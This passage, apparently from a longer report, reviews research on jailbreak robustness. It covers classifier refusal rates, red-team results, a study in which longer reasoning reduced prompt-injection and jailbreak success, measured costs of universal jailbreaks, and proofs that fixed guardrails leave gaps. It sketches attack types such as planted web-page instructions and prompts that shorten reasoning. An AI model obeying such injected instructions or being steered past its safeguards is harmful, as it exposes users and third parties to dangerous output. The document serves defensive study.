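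The reduction in refusals is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which is more than seven times higher. But their rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% of their own rebuilt version. All these rates are low partly because the classifiers cover a narrow subject that few users ask about. A system that covered every kind of harmful request would probably refuse more.

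Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but needed considerable effort and automated tools. Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that evaded the older system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

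### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks. They did no adversarial training for these tests and did not warn the models about the attacks.

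Letting a model reason for longer helped it resist attacks when the rules were clear. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. In most settings, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few, it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

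Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

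People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle three levels are not meaningful. Even 22.6 attempts would be little obstacle to a patient person.

Longer reasoning did little against an automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to unclear rules rather than to the model. Much dangerous information also has harmless uses, and the attacker could often find a wording that the model's rules arguably allowed. Longer reasoning doesn't settle what an unclear rule means. Certain prompts also made the models reason less, which made them easier to fool, although a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.

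Reasoning adds far more computation than a probe. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it generates five times as much text as it would by giving the same answer directly. Unlike the other safeguards, longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers, so a developer may already be using it.

A version of o1 that accepts images also classified pictures attacked at a budget of 16/255 more accurately when it reasoned for longer. The attackers had prepared those pictures against a different model, so an attack designed for o1 would probably do more damage. For comparison, Zaremba and colleagues cite an image classifier by Wang and colleagues that reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. That is well above the ImageNet results described earlier, but it required adversarial training on about 5 billion examples.

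Longer reasoning may not replace adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and suggests lightly fine-tuning a model on attacked data first. A developer who hopes to avoid adversarial training altogether may therefore gain the least from extra reasoning.

### Prices for breaking whole systems

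Outsiders usually can't switch a company's safeguards on and off, but they can measure how much it costs to get past all of them together. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200. Jailbreaking the most resistant systems therefore costs at least 245 times as much as jailbreaking the least resistant one.

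A test like this ranks complete products, each combining a model with its safety training, refusal rules, filters and monitoring. Any of these, or the way they work together, could explain a difference in results. A product may also resist attacks because it refuses more requests of every kind. To measure the effect of one safeguard, a tester would have to attack the same model with and without it, as Sharma and colleagues did with their classifiers, and adapt the attack each time.

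The figure of $14,200 is also a minimum. Finding a universal jailbreak might have cost $15,000 or $10 million, and the price can fall suddenly if someone publishes a method that works.

### Why no fixed set of guardrails is enough

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that any fixed set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The paper appeared in a journal in May 2026.

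Suppose a checker could prove, for some large n and some forbidden prompt x, the statement "no program of length n or less can output the prompt x". Then a short program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, then output the prompt it refers to. The only part of this program that gets longer as n grows is the number n itself, which takes just 20 bits to write when n is a million. The program is therefore shorter than n and outputs x, which contradicts the proved statement. So the checker can't prove any statement of this kind once n is large enough, although infinitely many of them are true.

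The step from there to jailbreaks is the weak point. The statements that the checker can't prove are about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. The conclusion also can't hold for every guardrail, since one that blocks every prompt lets no harmful ones through.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states that no guardrail that inspects an AI agent's programs before they run can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. It would have to decide from the code alone what any program will do, which no algorithm can. A finite list of banned programs must also miss some, since there are infinitely many dangerous ones. A guardrail can block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones, so the choice is between missed attacks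 and over-refusal.

Neither argument shows how hard the remaining gaps are to find. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't provide attackers with a method for finding them, and that each update to the guardrails can make attackers' work harder because old prompts may stop working. The theorem holds whether finding a jailbreak costs $58 or millions of dollars.

NIST presents the proof as a reason to give up the "one and done" approach to security. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly search for new attacks and that developers update the guardrails after each discovery and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Under this advice, a developer who avoids the computation of adversarial training must keep paying for testing. Much of that spending is on human work, which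 carries the risks to testers described earlier.
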